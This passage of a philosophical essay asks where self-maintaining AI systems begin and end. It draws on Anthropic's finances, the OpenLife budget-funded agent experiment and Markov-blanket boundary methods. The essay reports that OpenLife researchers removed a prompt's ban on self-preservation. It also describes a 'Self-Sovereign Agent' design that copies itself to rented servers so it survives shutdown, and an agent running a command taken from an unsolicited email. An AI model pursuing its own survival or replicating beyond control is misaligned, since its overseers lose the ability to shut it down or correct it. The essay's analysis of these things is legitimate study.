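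Preserving the weights is the cheapest step in the loop and perhaps the least dependable. Even a company close to bankruptcy could afford to store them. But nothing in the loop makes the company keep a particular set of weights, and it may retrain or retire a model when a better one is ready.

### Who pays for the upkeep?

Anthropic's accounts, which it published in October and November 2026, show that sales did not pay for this loop in 2025. Revenue was about $4.6 billion. Computing and infrastructure cost about $7.4 billion, or 160% of revenue, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026), and the company also had to pay wages. Deutscher's *Leaked Anthropic IPO filing reveals $8B operating loss, rapid revenue growth* (2026) reports an operating loss of roughly $8 billion.

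Parekh (2026) calculates in *AI*, a newsletter post on the filing, that Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for each dollar of revenue in early 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. The company made an operating profit of $974 million in that quarter. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue rose again, to $17.0 billion, but the company returned to an operating loss of $567 million.

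Anthropic blamed its loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing bought under short-term contracts, which cost far more than long-term ones, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion. Sales now roughly cover the company's running costs, though the price of computing can determine whether it makes a profit or a loss.

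Much of the computing is for models that are not yet on sale. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, when revenue was $16.3 billion. The split is uncertain, because his $9.7 billion figure for research computing exceeds the $8.9 billion that Global Data Center Hub gives for all computing. If the serving cost is right, revenue was nearly seven times the cost of running the deployed models. Revenue has covered the company's other costs less easily, including the training of successors.

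Investors have supplied far more money than the company has used. Parekh reports that by the end of June 2026 the company had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. It had therefore used a net total of about $9 billion over its whole life. In the first half of the year, it received $3.9 billion in cash from operations and $110.8 billion from fundraising, about 28 times as much.

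The public share sale added to this. On 17 November Anthropic planned to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise about $59 billion at the midpoint. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that the final offering was larger, at about $81 billion.

Whether the company maintains itself may not depend much on where its money comes from. A chick embryo lives on yolk that a hen supplied, yet it builds its own body. A young company can likewise live on investors' money while its own staff fill vacancies and renew contracts.

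The source of the company's money matters more to whether the weights belong to the loop. If investors pay the wages, the jobs don't depend on what the weights earn. In 2023 Anthropic's revenue was only $41 million, so its weights were maintained but contributed little in return, like C₁ in Montévil and Mossio's illustration. The early models also helped to support the company by attracting capital, since worse models would probably have attracted less. But investors were also paying for models that the company had yet to build.

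Anthropic now has to keep earning because it has promised to spend about $895.4 billion, according to Rijo, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. That is more than 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Customers have promised much less. At the end of June, by Kahn's account, they had contracted for about $10.8 billion of services that Anthropic had yet to deliver, while Anthropic's own fixed or minimum purchase commitments were about $265.6 billion. About 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay according to use, and many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice.

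This makes the company precarious in roughly the enactive sense. If its staff stopped selling and negotiating, customers would leave, contracts would lapse, and eventually the company couldn't pay wages. It would decline more slowly than a bacterium that stopped maintaining itself. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, enough to cover about two years of operating expenses at the third quarter's rate.

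### Suppliers that are also customers

Sales and investment are not always easy to separate, because the same company can have several roles. In *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, Forlini (2026) describes how Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with computing, invest in it, buy its models and compete with it. Anthropic warns that they could put their own computing needs first. If one of them invests a billion dollars and Anthropic spends it on that company's cloud service, the money pays for upkeep and returns to the investor without any outside customer buying an answer.

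Anthropic also reaches many of its customers through two of these companies, Amazon and Google. According to *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese news report by 龙 that draws on Reuters, 47% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came through their platforms, up from 11% in 2023. The platforms took about 16 cents of each dollar. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and Amazon and Google were responsible for collecting 60% of it.

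Broadcom leases AI chips to Anthropic and also lends it money for the rent. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the loans can reach $42 billion and that the 9% interest builds up instead of falling due in cash. Until the loans are repaid, Broadcom is paying for the upkeep it supplies. Anthropic will have to repay them later with money from sales or other investors.

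The company may still maintain itself, but all this makes it harder to say how much of the loop is the company's own work. Anthropic negotiates the loans and leases, but the lenders and lessors have their own reasons to keep Anthropic going.

### Four harder cases

A developer funded mainly by advertising gets its money from advertisers, who may never use its model. Advertising brought in about 98% of Meta's revenue in 2024, the year it released Llama 3.1 as a free download. That revenue paid for Llama's engineers, but Llama's answers earned Meta very little directly, so Llama did little to maintain the company. Meta's other neural networks, which choose the posts and adverts that people see, help bring in the advertising revenue, so they are much more plausibly part of the loop that maintains the company. A chatbot with adverts beside its answers would be somewhere in between, because better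 answers would keep more people looking at the adverts.

A developer can also rent all its computers. Anthropic comes close to doing so. In the first half of 2026 it spent $482 million on property and equipment, while holding about $321.4 billion of signed leases that had not yet begun. Even in its programme of dedicated data centres, partners find the land and power and manage the sites.

A hermit crab is in a similar position because it lives in a shell that a snail made. It doesn't repair the shell, but it looks for a new one when it needs to, and nobody doubts that it maintains itself. Similarly, a company that rents chips maintains its access to them, while others maintain the chips themselves. Anthropic's software can spread work across four families of chip, which makes it easier to switch between them. However, some of its power and data-centre agreements run for 20 years, and those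 are harder to leave.

Renting therefore doesn't disqualify the company, but it puts the machines that run every instance, and turn electricity into heat, outside the company's boundary. The company maintains itself mostly through posts, software and contracts, and the argument that it does so depends much less on its being a dissipative system than the argument for the data centre did.

Suppose a developer that sells several models, such as Anthropic, withdraws one and its customers switch to another. Revenue hardly changes, so no job or contract depended on that particular weights file. By Di Paolo and Thompson's unplugging test, no single file is an enabling condition for the business as long as another can take its place, although the company would be in serious trouble if it lost them all. Similarly, a cell breaks down its protein molecules and makes new ones while the structure they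 form persists. The company maintains a supply of models to sell, and each weights file is part of that supply only for a time.

An open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, may remain available after its developer no longer exists. BigScience, a temporary collaboration of about a thousand researchers, released the language model BLOOM in 2022. The project ended, but BLOOM is still available because a hosting site and various users keep copies.

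No part of BigScience now maintains BLOOM. The people who do this work have no common management or accounts, and most could switch to another model without much trouble. Together they may maintain BLOOM, but it is a stretch to call them one self-maintaining system, and BLOOM gives them little that would help keep such a system going.

### Wider than the company

Other firms provide so much of a developer's upkeep that one could widen the boundary to include them. The largest candidates are the economy as a whole and "capital". In *Capital* (1867), Karl Marx described a circuit in which money buys materials and labour, workers turn the materials into goods, and selling the goods brings in more money to start again. He called value moving through this circuit an "automatic subject", as if it kept itself going through the people who served it. Luhmann also treated the economy as self-producing.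 In *Die Wirtschaft der Gesellschaft* (1988), he described its elements as payments, each of which gives somebody the means to make another.

There is a strong case that the economy maintains itself. It includes the people who repair power stations, build chip factories and train technicians, so it relies on outside upkeep much less than a company does. But the economy would survive the failure of Anthropic, and it functioned without language models until a few years ago. A more broadly defined system does more of its own upkeep but depends less on any particular set of weights.

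Tracing payments doesn't show where the system ends. Anthropic pays Amazon, which pays utilities, which pay for fuel. Anthropic's engineers buy bread, which adds bakers and wheat farmers. Closure of constraints excludes the Sun, which gets nothing back, and anyone who uses a free chatbot and does nothing in return. But most firms in a trading economy both give and receive something. Montévil and Mossio's rule that a closed set must not split into two separate closed sets does little to narrow the system, because trade connects nearly all of these firms.

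A stricter rule would include only parts that couldn't carry on without the others. If a public utility lost Anthropic as a customer, it could sell the power to someone else, so it doesn't depend on Anthropic the way an enzyme depends on a ribosome. But Anthropic also plans to power some sites with gas-fired plants purpose-built on site, and Global Data Center Hub argues that such a plant has little to fall back on if its tenant stops paying. By this rule, the gas plant may belong inside the boundary with the company, while Amazon stays outside because it has many other customers.

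That seems a sensible result, but it depends on the market. Another developer might quickly take over the site and its gas plant while computing power is scarce, but in a glut perhaps nobody would want them. The boundary would move as demand for computing rose and fell, even if nothing changed in the company, the plant or the contract between them.

The list of parts also depends on the period considered. To keep running for the next hour, a model needs working chips, pumps and electricity, but not the bakers. Over 20 years, the company needs new engineers, and so it needs schools and universities. Montévil and Mossio define constraints relative to a time scale, so a shorter period gives a shorter list. A shorter period also leaves out slow repairs, such as replacing worn-out chips, which are a large part of why self-maintenance is difficult.

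Luhmann's boundary around an organisation doesn't tend to spread in this way. However much Anthropic and Amazon rely on each other, each makes its own decisions and has to treat the other's as facts about its environment. The boundary doesn't move when the price of computing changes. But the chips, the electricity and the engineers are outside it, and the weights are inside only as a programme that the company's decisions can replace.

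## Does an AI agent that must pay its own bills maintain itself?

An AI company depends on paying customers, but an individual model gets its electricity whether or not its answers earn money. Several projects have tried to change this by giving an AI agent its own budget. The agent pays for each call to a language model from this budget and stops running when the money runs out. How long it lasts then depends partly on what it does, just as a bacterium's survival depends partly on how it searches for sugar.

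### A budget in place of a metabolism

The best-documented attempt is *OpenLife*, an artificial-life project by Masumori, Doi and colleagues in which an agent counts as dead when its budget runs out. The agents are built on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to messaging services and other tools. The model retains nothing between sessions, so when a timer called the heartbeat activates the agent, the software loads text files that describe who the agent is and how it has decided to act. The agent can then write code, post online, message other agents and edit those files.

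The researchers ran six agents, starting with one called sami on 27 March 2026, and reported on about twelve weeks. Sami and uro ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, liv and ne on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and "me" on GPT-5.4. The sixth, nyx, ran on a local copy of Gemma 4 26B, a small Google model whose weights anyone can download. A seventh agent, kei, changed code and settings under human supervision and did not have to support itself.

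Sami also publishes its own accounts of the experiment. One of them, sami openlife's *$600 to Live* (2026), describes how the agent nearly used up its daily budget at the start. The heartbeat woke the agent every five minutes through the night. Each time, it read its files, found nothing to do and wrote that it was going back to sleep. It did this more than 40 times, which cost 85 cents of its $1 daily limit. One of the researchers then lengthened the interval, and later the agents could set it themselves.

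A resting bacterium still uses energy because its parts keep wearing out. An OpenLife agent pays only when something wakes it, so an agent with $600 and no alarms could keep the money indefinitely. The safest way for it to avoid running out of money is therefore to do nothing, and it would then persist the way a weights file does on a disk. Sami's account also mentions a thirty-day deadline to start earning a living "or die". A deadline makes the budget more like hunger, but the researchers extended this one.

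### What the agents earned

Each agent started with $600, and none earned enough to keep running once that was spent, so from 9 May the researchers gave the agents an allowance of $15 a day. According to *What $15 a Day Buys You*, a post by samiopenlife on sami's blog, an agent that goes over the limit now stops until 7 a.m. Tokyo time, when the next day's money arrives. It would restart then even if it had sold nothing.

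The only success in the published results came in mid-June, when a stranger paid $5 for a short book Sami had compiled from 20 of its essays. At $15 a day, that pays for eight hours. In August, samiopenlife's *What It's Like When the Fourth Volume Sells* reported eleven sales since June, for a total of $55, or less than four days' allowance.

The blog's larger sums need some correction. The $2,370 in the title of samiopenlife's *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned* is a nominal $30 a day multiplied by 79 days, while the post on the allowance uses $15 a day. An early post, sami openlife's *I'm an AI Agent With a $600 Budget* (2026), puts actual spending at $12 to $15 a day. At that rate $600 lasts 40 to 50 days, which fits an allowance that began after 43 days. Adding the allowance to the $600 brings total spending to roughly $1,100 by day 79.

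The $50 was a client's payment for a bot that sami built in its second week. Masumori and colleagues omit this payment and call the book sale the first income an agent earned outside any task they had assigned, so they may have been involved in the bot job. Even counting both the payment and the book sale, sami had earned about 5% of its running costs.

Masumori and colleagues give two reasons for the shortfall. The agents' software was not yet good enough at sustained work that nobody had assigned, and agents have very few ways to earn money online. Sign-up pages require phone numbers and puzzles meant to exclude machines. According to sami, one writing site banned it, another suspended it, and each job on a marketplace for agents drew between 16 and 29 bids. Newer models would probably do the paid work better, but they would still be barred from sites that prohibit automated accounts.

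They write that their agents do not yet sustain themselves and that outside income is negligible. They claim neither closure nor autopoiesis. They also noticed that a model that competently solves a problem it is given is much worse at finding problems whose solution would keep it going. That seems too general a conclusion to draw from six agents with few legal ways to make money, though it describes what happened to them.

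### How much the researchers did

The agents also became more active without prompting, but the researchers had changed their instructions. OpenClaw's standard prompt described the agent as a personal assistant with no independent goals and instructed it not to pursue self-preservation. In late April, Masumori and colleagues removed this wording, described the agent as artificial life living in the real world, and relabelled "Assistant" and "User" in its logs as "Self" and "Other". The number of messages that agents sent when nobody had written in the previous 15 minutes then rose steeply.

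If an agent starts talking about survival after a ban on such talk is removed from its prompt, it may only be following its new instructions. Masumori and colleagues concede that they cannot tell whether this explains the change. The date of the prompt change is also uncertain, since sami openlife's *Week 1* (2026) describes sami and a human collaborator rewriting the prompt on the fifth day, several weeks earlier. The researchers also added tools and sensors throughout the run, often at the agents' request, and the agents could find out that they were part of an artificial-life experiment.

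People also did much of the upkeep. They opened accounts, repaired failures and installed changes the agents asked for. When GitHub banned sami in its first week, one collaborator set up a replacement server for its code and another gave it a cloud server. Masumori set up the shop and the payment system for the fourth volume of essays. The budget covered model calls but not this labour, so an agent that balanced its budget would still have relied on free repairs.

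The agents did some of their own upkeep. Liv once accepted a password-like key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking who had sent it. Afterwards the agents began recording in memory how far they trusted each contact. When one of them exposed a fraudulent job site, the others received the warning too. These records describe an agent's surroundings and help protect its money and accounts.

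### Automaton and the self-sovereign agent

Conway Research describes its open-source Automaton as an agent that improves and copies itself, with the rule "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." This description of the design doesn't establish that any Automaton has covered its costs. Automaton's creator has been buying the servers that the agents run on.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a path from today's agents to ones that need no human sponsor. An agent would first earn enough to cover its model calls, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. It could still be lost if someone shut down its server, so a more advanced agent would rent other servers and copy itself to them. The most advanced would also rewrite its own strategies and code. Qu and colleagues argue that the necessary techniques already exist separately. However, they have not built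 such an agent, and they acknowledge that there is little evidence that agents can support themselves for long.

If someone did build one, it would take over some of the work that people did in OpenLife, such as finding a new server after losing the old one. It would still rent the server, as Anthropic mostly does, and people would repair it.

### The agent's files and its rented weights

An agent that pays its own way needs a boundary, if only to settle whose money it is. OpenLife's agents have parts of very different kinds:

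| Part | Who supplies it | What the agent's success or failure changes |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and policy files | The agent, using a language model | Their contents |
| Budget | The researchers, apart from a little income | The balance, though the allowance arrives regardless |
| Accounts and shop pages | Mostly the researchers, on other companies' sites | Whether a site keeps or bans the account |
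| Server | The researchers or a cloud company | Nothing, while someone else pays |
| Weights | Anthropic, Google or OpenAI | Nothing |

Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, define a persistent agent as its identity, its memory and its "body", meaning its code, prompts, tools and policies. They treat the model, the machine and the chat service as replaceable. To test this, they moved an established agent to another host, from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude, and to a different chat service. Its identity record, memory, code version and task history survived each move. Zhao and Zhao do not claim that the agent behaved the same afterwards.

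Sami may have been through a similar change. Its post from the fourth day lists its model as Claude Opus, but the published results list Claude Sonnet 4.6. If both are right, the agent's weights changed while its name and files stayed the same. samiopenlife's *What Persists When You Forget Everything* describes the files as sami's own and the weights as something it inherits and doesn't "author".

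Between sessions, this boundary contains a folder of text, some passwords and a sum of money, none of which needs a flow of energy to keep its order. The electricity flows through rented chips outside the boundary. Copying the folder would also produce two agents with the same name and memories, both with a claim to one budget. Zhao and Zhao deal with this by keeping a record of which copy has the authority to continue, and they leave that decision to people.

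The files do form a loop, however, because they shape what the agent does in a session, and the agent rewrites them during that session for the next one. After about ten weeks, sami's memory contained a main network of 2,690 facts, events and other items with 10,210 links between them. One cluster, which a language model labelled "Monetization Dead Ends", concerned failed attempts to earn money. By Barandiaran and Almendros's standard of self-sustaining habits, such an agent has a better claim to be an individual than an ordinary chatbot, because its actions can strengthen its habits.

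A program divides recent activity into actions and their outcomes. A language model then judges how each action went, in words instead of a score. If the same lesson recurs across several episodes, another program proposes a change to the policy file, which the agent may follow or ignore. An agent that had wasted money on hopeless job applications could start making fewer of them this way, without any change to the model's weights.

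The agents' writing also grew more distinct. Masumori and colleagues measured how easily the six could be told apart by the content of their self-directed output. The score rose from near zero in early April to a peak in mid-May, then stayed well above its starting level. The agents' files and histories are a likely cause, although new prompts and tools, or a change of model, could also have contributed. The score covers all six agents together, so it doesn't measure how far sami and uro, which shared a model, diverged from each other.

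But the pressure to survive affects the policy file only indirectly. A lesson enters the file because a rented model judged that something went well, and the model can be wrong about what keeps the agent going. By the 99th day, sami had written 170 essays and sold one copy of its book. samiopenlife's *170 Essays, 1 Sale* concludes that "staying alive" had come to mean continuing to write, rather than maintaining whatever paid for the writing. The agent received an allowance every morning, so nothing forced it to correct this.

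This pressure has almost no effect on the model's weights. If all of sami's $15 a day went to Anthropic, it would be about one part in 12 million of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic would keep Claude Sonnet 4.6 just as long if sami went bankrupt, and sami's success would not change what the model had learned. A self-funding agent could switch to a cheaper or more capable model, so its need for money might influence which model it rents, but not that model's weights.

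The scrambling test would give a different result for each part, though sami could lose money whether the test mixed up its records of which sites had banned it or damaged the model's knowledge of English. Only the records came from sami's own efforts to keep going. Anthropic had trained the model before sami existed, for customers in general.

OpenLife is designed to keep what its agents learn in editable text, so the agents' weights stay as their developers left them. This could change most easily for nyx, because its weights are on a local machine and anyone with enough computing power can retrain Gemma. If nyx spent part of its earnings on retraining, and kept the new weights only when they helped it earn more, its success or failure would start to shape what the network represents.

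## Can the right boundary be discovered, or must it be chosen?

A boundary around Anthropic can exclude the data centres it rents, or include a gas plant that has no other customer. A boundary around an OpenLife agent can include only its files, or the chips as well. So far, choosing between such boundaries has meant judging what counts as upkeep, but some researchers hope to calculate the boundary instead. One proposal is to find variables that statistically separate a system from everything else. Another is to find the division at which information matters most to survival. Other researchers think that an observer has to choose the boundary, however good the data.

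### Searching a network for a Markov blanket

The free energy principle relies on statistical boundaries called Markov blankets. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced them in 1988 for diagrams in which arrows show what directly influences what. The blanket of any chosen part of the diagram consists of its parents (whatever has an arrow into it), its children (whatever it has an arrow into) and its co-parents (its children's other parents).

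A variable's Markov blanket includes its co-parents, which are the other causes of its effects. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) explains why with an example adapted from Pearl. Movement in a house can set off a burglar alarm, and so can a power surge. The two are unrelated, but someone who hears the alarm and then learns that there was no surge will think movement more likely. The surge therefore carries information about the movement and belongs on its blanket.

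A diagram of a real AI company would be enormous, but a toy version, with an arrow for each influence, shows how the search would work. Technicians repair the chips, the chips produce answers for customers, the customers pay the managers, and the managers instruct the technicians. A rival's engineers improve the rival's model, and that model also influences what the customers buy.

| Inside | Blanket | Outside |
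|---|---|---|
| Chips | Technicians, customers, the rival's model | Managers, the rival's engineers |
| Chips and technicians | Managers, customers, the rival's model | The rival's engineers |
| Chips, technicians and managers | Customers, the rival's model | The rival's engineers |

Every row follows the rule, but the rule gives a blanket for any starting point, so it can't show which starting point is right. It also includes the rival's model in all three blankets as a co-parent, although nobody would call a competitor's product part of the company's boundary.

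In 2013 Friston used a simulated "primordial soup" to show how a starting point might emerge. Particles drifted in a thick fluid and interacted through short-range forces until they formed a blob. Friston recorded which particles affected which others electrochemically and took the eight most densely connected as the inside. The blanket consisted of the particles that affected those eight, the particles the eight affected, and any other particles that affected the latter. He called a blanket particle sensory if something outside influenced it, and active otherwise. The blanket surrounded the eight much as a membrane surrounds a cell. Bruineberg and colleagues find this unsurprising, because particles with short-range forces mostly affect nearby particles.

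They also object that Friston counted only electrochemical influences and ignored the mechanical forces in the same simulation. A different threshold for what counts as a connection would have changed the diagram too. Anyone applying this method to an AI company would face the same decisions. Chips in one rack exchange far more data than any two employees do, so a search for the densest data traffic would probably pick out a rack. A search based on payments might pick out a group of firms that trade heavily.

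### Blankets inside blankets

Friston and his collaborators expect to find more than one blanket. In *The Markov blankets of life*, Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018) argue that a living thing consists of blankets within blankets. A cell has one, and so do the organ it belongs to and the whole animal. A blanket can also extend beyond the body. The water boatman, an insect, breathes underwater from air bubbles that it traps with tiny hairs. Kirchhoff and colleagues count the bubbles as part of its blanket because the insect could not keep itself going underwater without them.

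*An Active Inference Account of Touch and Verbal Communication in Therapy* applies the idea to institutions, describing an organisation, and even a nation, as a large Markov blanket with smaller ones inside it. On this view a chip, a data centre and a company can all be systems at once, and asking which is the real one is like asking whether the liver or the person is the real living thing. But AI companies don't nest as neatly as organs do. Anthropic uses a data centre that SpaceXAI owns, so the blanket around each company would cut across the other's operations.

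Kirchhoff and colleagues offer a way to rule out some boundaries. Two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam can synchronise, because each moves the beam a little and the beam moves the other. The beam is a Markov blanket between them, so in a minimal sense each clock "infers" what the other is doing. Kirchhoff and colleagues call this mere active inference and don't consider the clocks autonomous. They say an autonomous system chooses between actions by predicting the results, as an animal does when it avoids a riverbank because it might drown.

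This standard excludes a weights file on a disk but leaves several other candidates. Google's cooling controller compares sequences of fan speeds by their predicted effects on temperature. A company compares budgets, and an agent such as sami can compare ways of earning money. Each could arguably count as autonomous by this standard, although the controller does nothing to replace its own hardware.

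### An algorithm that looks for objects

Since blankets are so plentiful, a search needs a way to rank them. The most developed attempt is by Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*. They note that the number of blankets grows explosively with the number of components. Finding them is NP-hard even when nothing moves, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every large case. They add Occam's razor, a principle from outside the free energy framework, and look for the division that gives the simplest description of how everything moves.

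Their algorithm starts with measurements of many small elements over time. It summarises them with three groups of variables, s for the environment, b for the boundary and z for the inside of the object, which change according to

ds/dt = f_s(s, b) + noise
db/dt = f_b(s, b, z) + noise
dz/dt = f_z(b, z) + noise

The first equation omits the inside and the third omits the environment, so the two can affect each other only through the boundary. The algorithm also gives each element a label (inside, boundary or environment) that can change from moment to moment. An element can't go from inside to environment without first being part of the boundary. The algorithm alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the variables until they fit the measurements. Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times on each problem and kept the solution with the best combined score for accuracy and simplicity.

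Movable labels matter because a flame has no fixed parts. On simulated burning fuses, the algorithm usually labelled the burning zone as the object, with a boundary at its front and back, and followed it along the fuse. It sometimes labelled the burnt part as the object instead, but that solution scored lower. A variable in the environment tracked the flame's position best, while the one inside the flame mainly tracked its heat output.

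The method found two common solutions for Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which a swinging ball knocks another off the far end of a row. In the more frequent one, whichever balls were moving were the object and the nearly stationary ones were the environment. In the other, the ball swinging on one side was the object, the one swinging on the other side was the environment, and the stationary balls were the boundary. An earlier method with fixed labels had picked the middle ball, however many were swinging.

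Beck and Ramstead also tested the algorithm on the Lorenz attractor, a set of equations whose solution loops chaotically around one centre and then another. The algorithm labelled one set of loops "object", the other "environment" and the crossings "boundary". Their last test used a simulated cell made of particles that attract and repel one another. The algorithm could use up to 11 objects and used five: the initial disorder, a simple membrane, a more complex membrane, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus.

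These are sensible ways to divide things up, but few of the objects maintain themselves. The balls in the cradle don't repair themselves, and one side of the Lorenz attractor isn't a physical thing. The algorithm searched the cell for parts and stages, so the result doesn't show whether a similar search would find the whole cell. Given years of temperature, repair and payment records from an AI company, the algorithm might find a compact description with the company as one object, but it would not test whether the company produced any of the conditions the company needed. Beck and Ramstead claim no metaphysical significance for their labels and value them for prediction and data compression. They add that this version, which assumes simple linear dynamics, can divide a system up but does not reliably predict what the system will do.

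### Is a blanket a real boundary?

Bruineberg and colleagues think that much of the literature has confused the map with the territory. A map shows both rivers and contour lines, but only the rivers exist in the landscape. Markov blankets began as a device for analysing a model, something like contour lines. Later writers treated them as physical edges that keep an organism separate from its surroundings, as if they were rivers. Bruineberg and colleagues call the analytical device a Pearl blanket and the supposed physical edge a Friston blanket. They argue that the success of Pearl blankets is no evidence for Friston blankets.

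Their best example is the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor's hammer can make neurons in the spine fire, and so can the patient's own command to move the leg. The hammer and the command are therefore co-parents of the firing, which puts the hammer on the blanket around part of the patient's nervous system. If a more detailed diagram included the tendon and the nerve signal it triggers, the signal would be on the blanket and the hammer would be outside it. The added detail moves the boundary, although nothing about the patient or the hammer has changed.

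The same thing happens in the toy company. If customers learn about the rival's model only from a review site, adding the site to the diagram puts it on the blanket in place of the rival's model. Neither diagram is wrong, but they can't both show where the company ends.

In *The empire strikes back*, one of 35 commentaries on *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Ramstead (2021) argues that the two kinds of blanket are the same mathematical object in different settings. His analogy is the number 1, which is the same number in the whole numbers and the real numbers, even though there are no whole numbers between 1 and 2 and infinitely many real numbers. He also defends instrumentalism, the view that scientific models are useful fictions. On this view, researchers can propose a model of an organism's boundary, test it against evidence and improve it without claiming to have discovered a boundary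 that exists in nature.

That is a reasonable defence of the method, but it implies that statistics alone won't reveal the boundary. Evidence can rank models only when they apply to the same data, and somebody has to choose the data. As Bruineberg and colleagues point out, a brain scan that records activity in small blocks of tissue can't support a model of individual neurons. Similarly, quarterly accounts can't support a model of individual chips.

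*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (Seth, Korbak and Tschantz, 2022) places the two kinds of blanket on a continuum. A researcher might start with a blanket as a statistical tool and gradually add features of the real boundary, such as the chemistry by which a cell makes its membrane, and so make stronger claims about the world. This seems right, but most of the evidence for self-maintenance would come from the added chemistry. In reply to a similar worry, Seth and colleagues say that the blanket still helps to specify the part of the model that deals with boundaries.

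*There is no "inference within a model"*, another of the commentaries, argues that neither kind of blanket can settle the philosophical dispute over whether the mind stops at the body's edge. *The fetus/infant*, a 2026 paper on mothers and babies, still takes the stronger reading. It says that Markov blankets put the self-made boundaries of autopoietic theory into precise mathematical terms. A Markov blanket does capture the separation that such a boundary creates, but its definition doesn't require the system to have made the boundary.

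### Loops and lost blankets

There is also a mathematical problem, because the rule of parents, children and co-parents works for diagrams without loops, and the toy company has a loop from chips to customers to managers to technicians and back to chips. In *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium*, Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues (2022) studied looped systems whose inside x and outside y connect only through a few intermediate variables b. They measured the conditional mutual information I(x; y | b), which is how much x still reveals about y once b is known. It is zero if b is a true Markov blanket.

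One test used two linked Lorenz systems, with six variables in all and ten million simulated runs. The result was above zero, so the linking variables were not a blanket. The other test used six simulated switches that influence one another at random. When the two switches in every pair influenced each other equally, the system settled into equilibrium and had a perfect blanket. With unequal influences it stayed out of equilibrium, and the further from equilibrium it was, the further it tended to be from having a blanket. This is awkward for a theory of living things, which are always out of equilibrium, as is a working data centre.

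Blankets fail here because past events have lasting effects in loops. Suppose a company raised its prices last year and lost many customers to a rival, which left the company poorer and the rival richer. Their bank balances would still be connected even if we knew what customers spend today. If customers were the only link between the companies, knowing customers' whole spending history would remove that connection. Beck and Ramstead avoid the problem by defining blankets over whole histories.

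*One person's modus ponens* (Ramstead, 2022) reports a proof that the probability of finding a blanket approaches one as systems gain more variables, if we accept "soft" blankets that let a little influence through. Aguilera and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only six variables and that larger systems might behave differently. But if nearly every large system has a blanket, we learn very little from finding one around a data centre. The result extends the free energy principle to more systems, but it makes blankets less useful for choosing between a data centre and a company.

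### Letting survival draw the line

Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest running their scrambling test on many possible systems and choosing the one whose survival depends most on information about its environment. In principle, the search has three steps:

1. Divide the world into a system and an environment, and choose a timescale and a range of starting conditions.
2. Run the scrambling test and record the fall in viability, ΔV.
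3. Repeat with other divisions, timescales and starting conditions, and keep the combination with the largest ΔV.

For starting conditions, Kolchinsky and Wolpert write the search as p* ∈ argmax ΔV(q), where q ranges over the possible starting distributions. More than one distribution may tie for the maximum. They propose that a system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a lot of semantic information, so the same search could find agents automatically. They leave open whether to maximise ΔV or another quantity, such as the amount of semantic information.

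Running this test on an AI company would be very hard. Even a model of the company with only 50 components, such as chips, pumps, posts, contracts and bank accounts, can be divided in about 10¹⁵ ways. Nobody can scramble a real company's knowledge of its market thousands of times, so the test would need a simulation that correctly predicted how the company would fail. It would also need a realistic range of starting conditions, which would be hard to estimate from the handful of leading AI developers. A researcher could instead compare only the four candidate boundaries, but would then have chosen the shortlist by judgement.

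Even a perfect simulation might not give a single answer, because the result could depend on the timescale. Anthropic's reserves could cover about two years of operating expenses, so scrambling its knowledge of its customers would hardly affect its survival over a week but could be fatal over five years. A data centre can overheat in minutes if its cooling system gets false readings. A search over short timescales would therefore favour the data centre, while one over long timescales might favour the company.

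The result also depends on which information is scrambled. If only the cooling controller's initial information is scrambled, its sensors will correct the error 30 seconds later, but scrambling every new reading will make the chips overheat. A company, however, can't quickly replace stored information such as its contracts and customer records. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's two versions of the test could therefore identify different systems.

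Another difficulty is that ΔV adds up across unrelated systems. In their simulation, an agent searching for food lost 22.1 bits of viability when they scrambled its information. Two such agents in separate worlds, treated as one system, would lose 44.2 bits, so a search for the largest ΔV would select the pair. It might likewise select Anthropic plus an unrelated bakery over Anthropic alone. Dividing the useful information by the total doesn't help, because the ratio is about 0.6 for one agent and for the pair.

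Measuring viability as a probability of survival changes the result again. Suppose scrambling cuts each agent's chance of survival from 0.9 to 0.5, a drop of 0.4. The chance that both survive falls from 0.81 to 0.25, a drop of 0.56, so the pair scores higher than either agent alone. If scrambling instead cuts each chance from 0.5 to 0.1, the drop is still 0.4 for one agent but only 0.24 for the pair, so the single agent scores higher. Montévil and Mossio's rule that a closed system must not split into two separate closed systems would exclude such pairs, but the rule would have to come from outside the search.

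Some systems survive because their surroundings hold information about them. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention a person with an artificial pancreas, a device that measures blood sugar and delivers insulin. They suggest that a future measure could scramble the device's information about the person. A language model on a server is in much the same position, because monitoring software detects faults and alerts technicians to what needs repair. The ordinary test would find little survival-related information in the model, while this reversed test would find a great deal in its surroundings.

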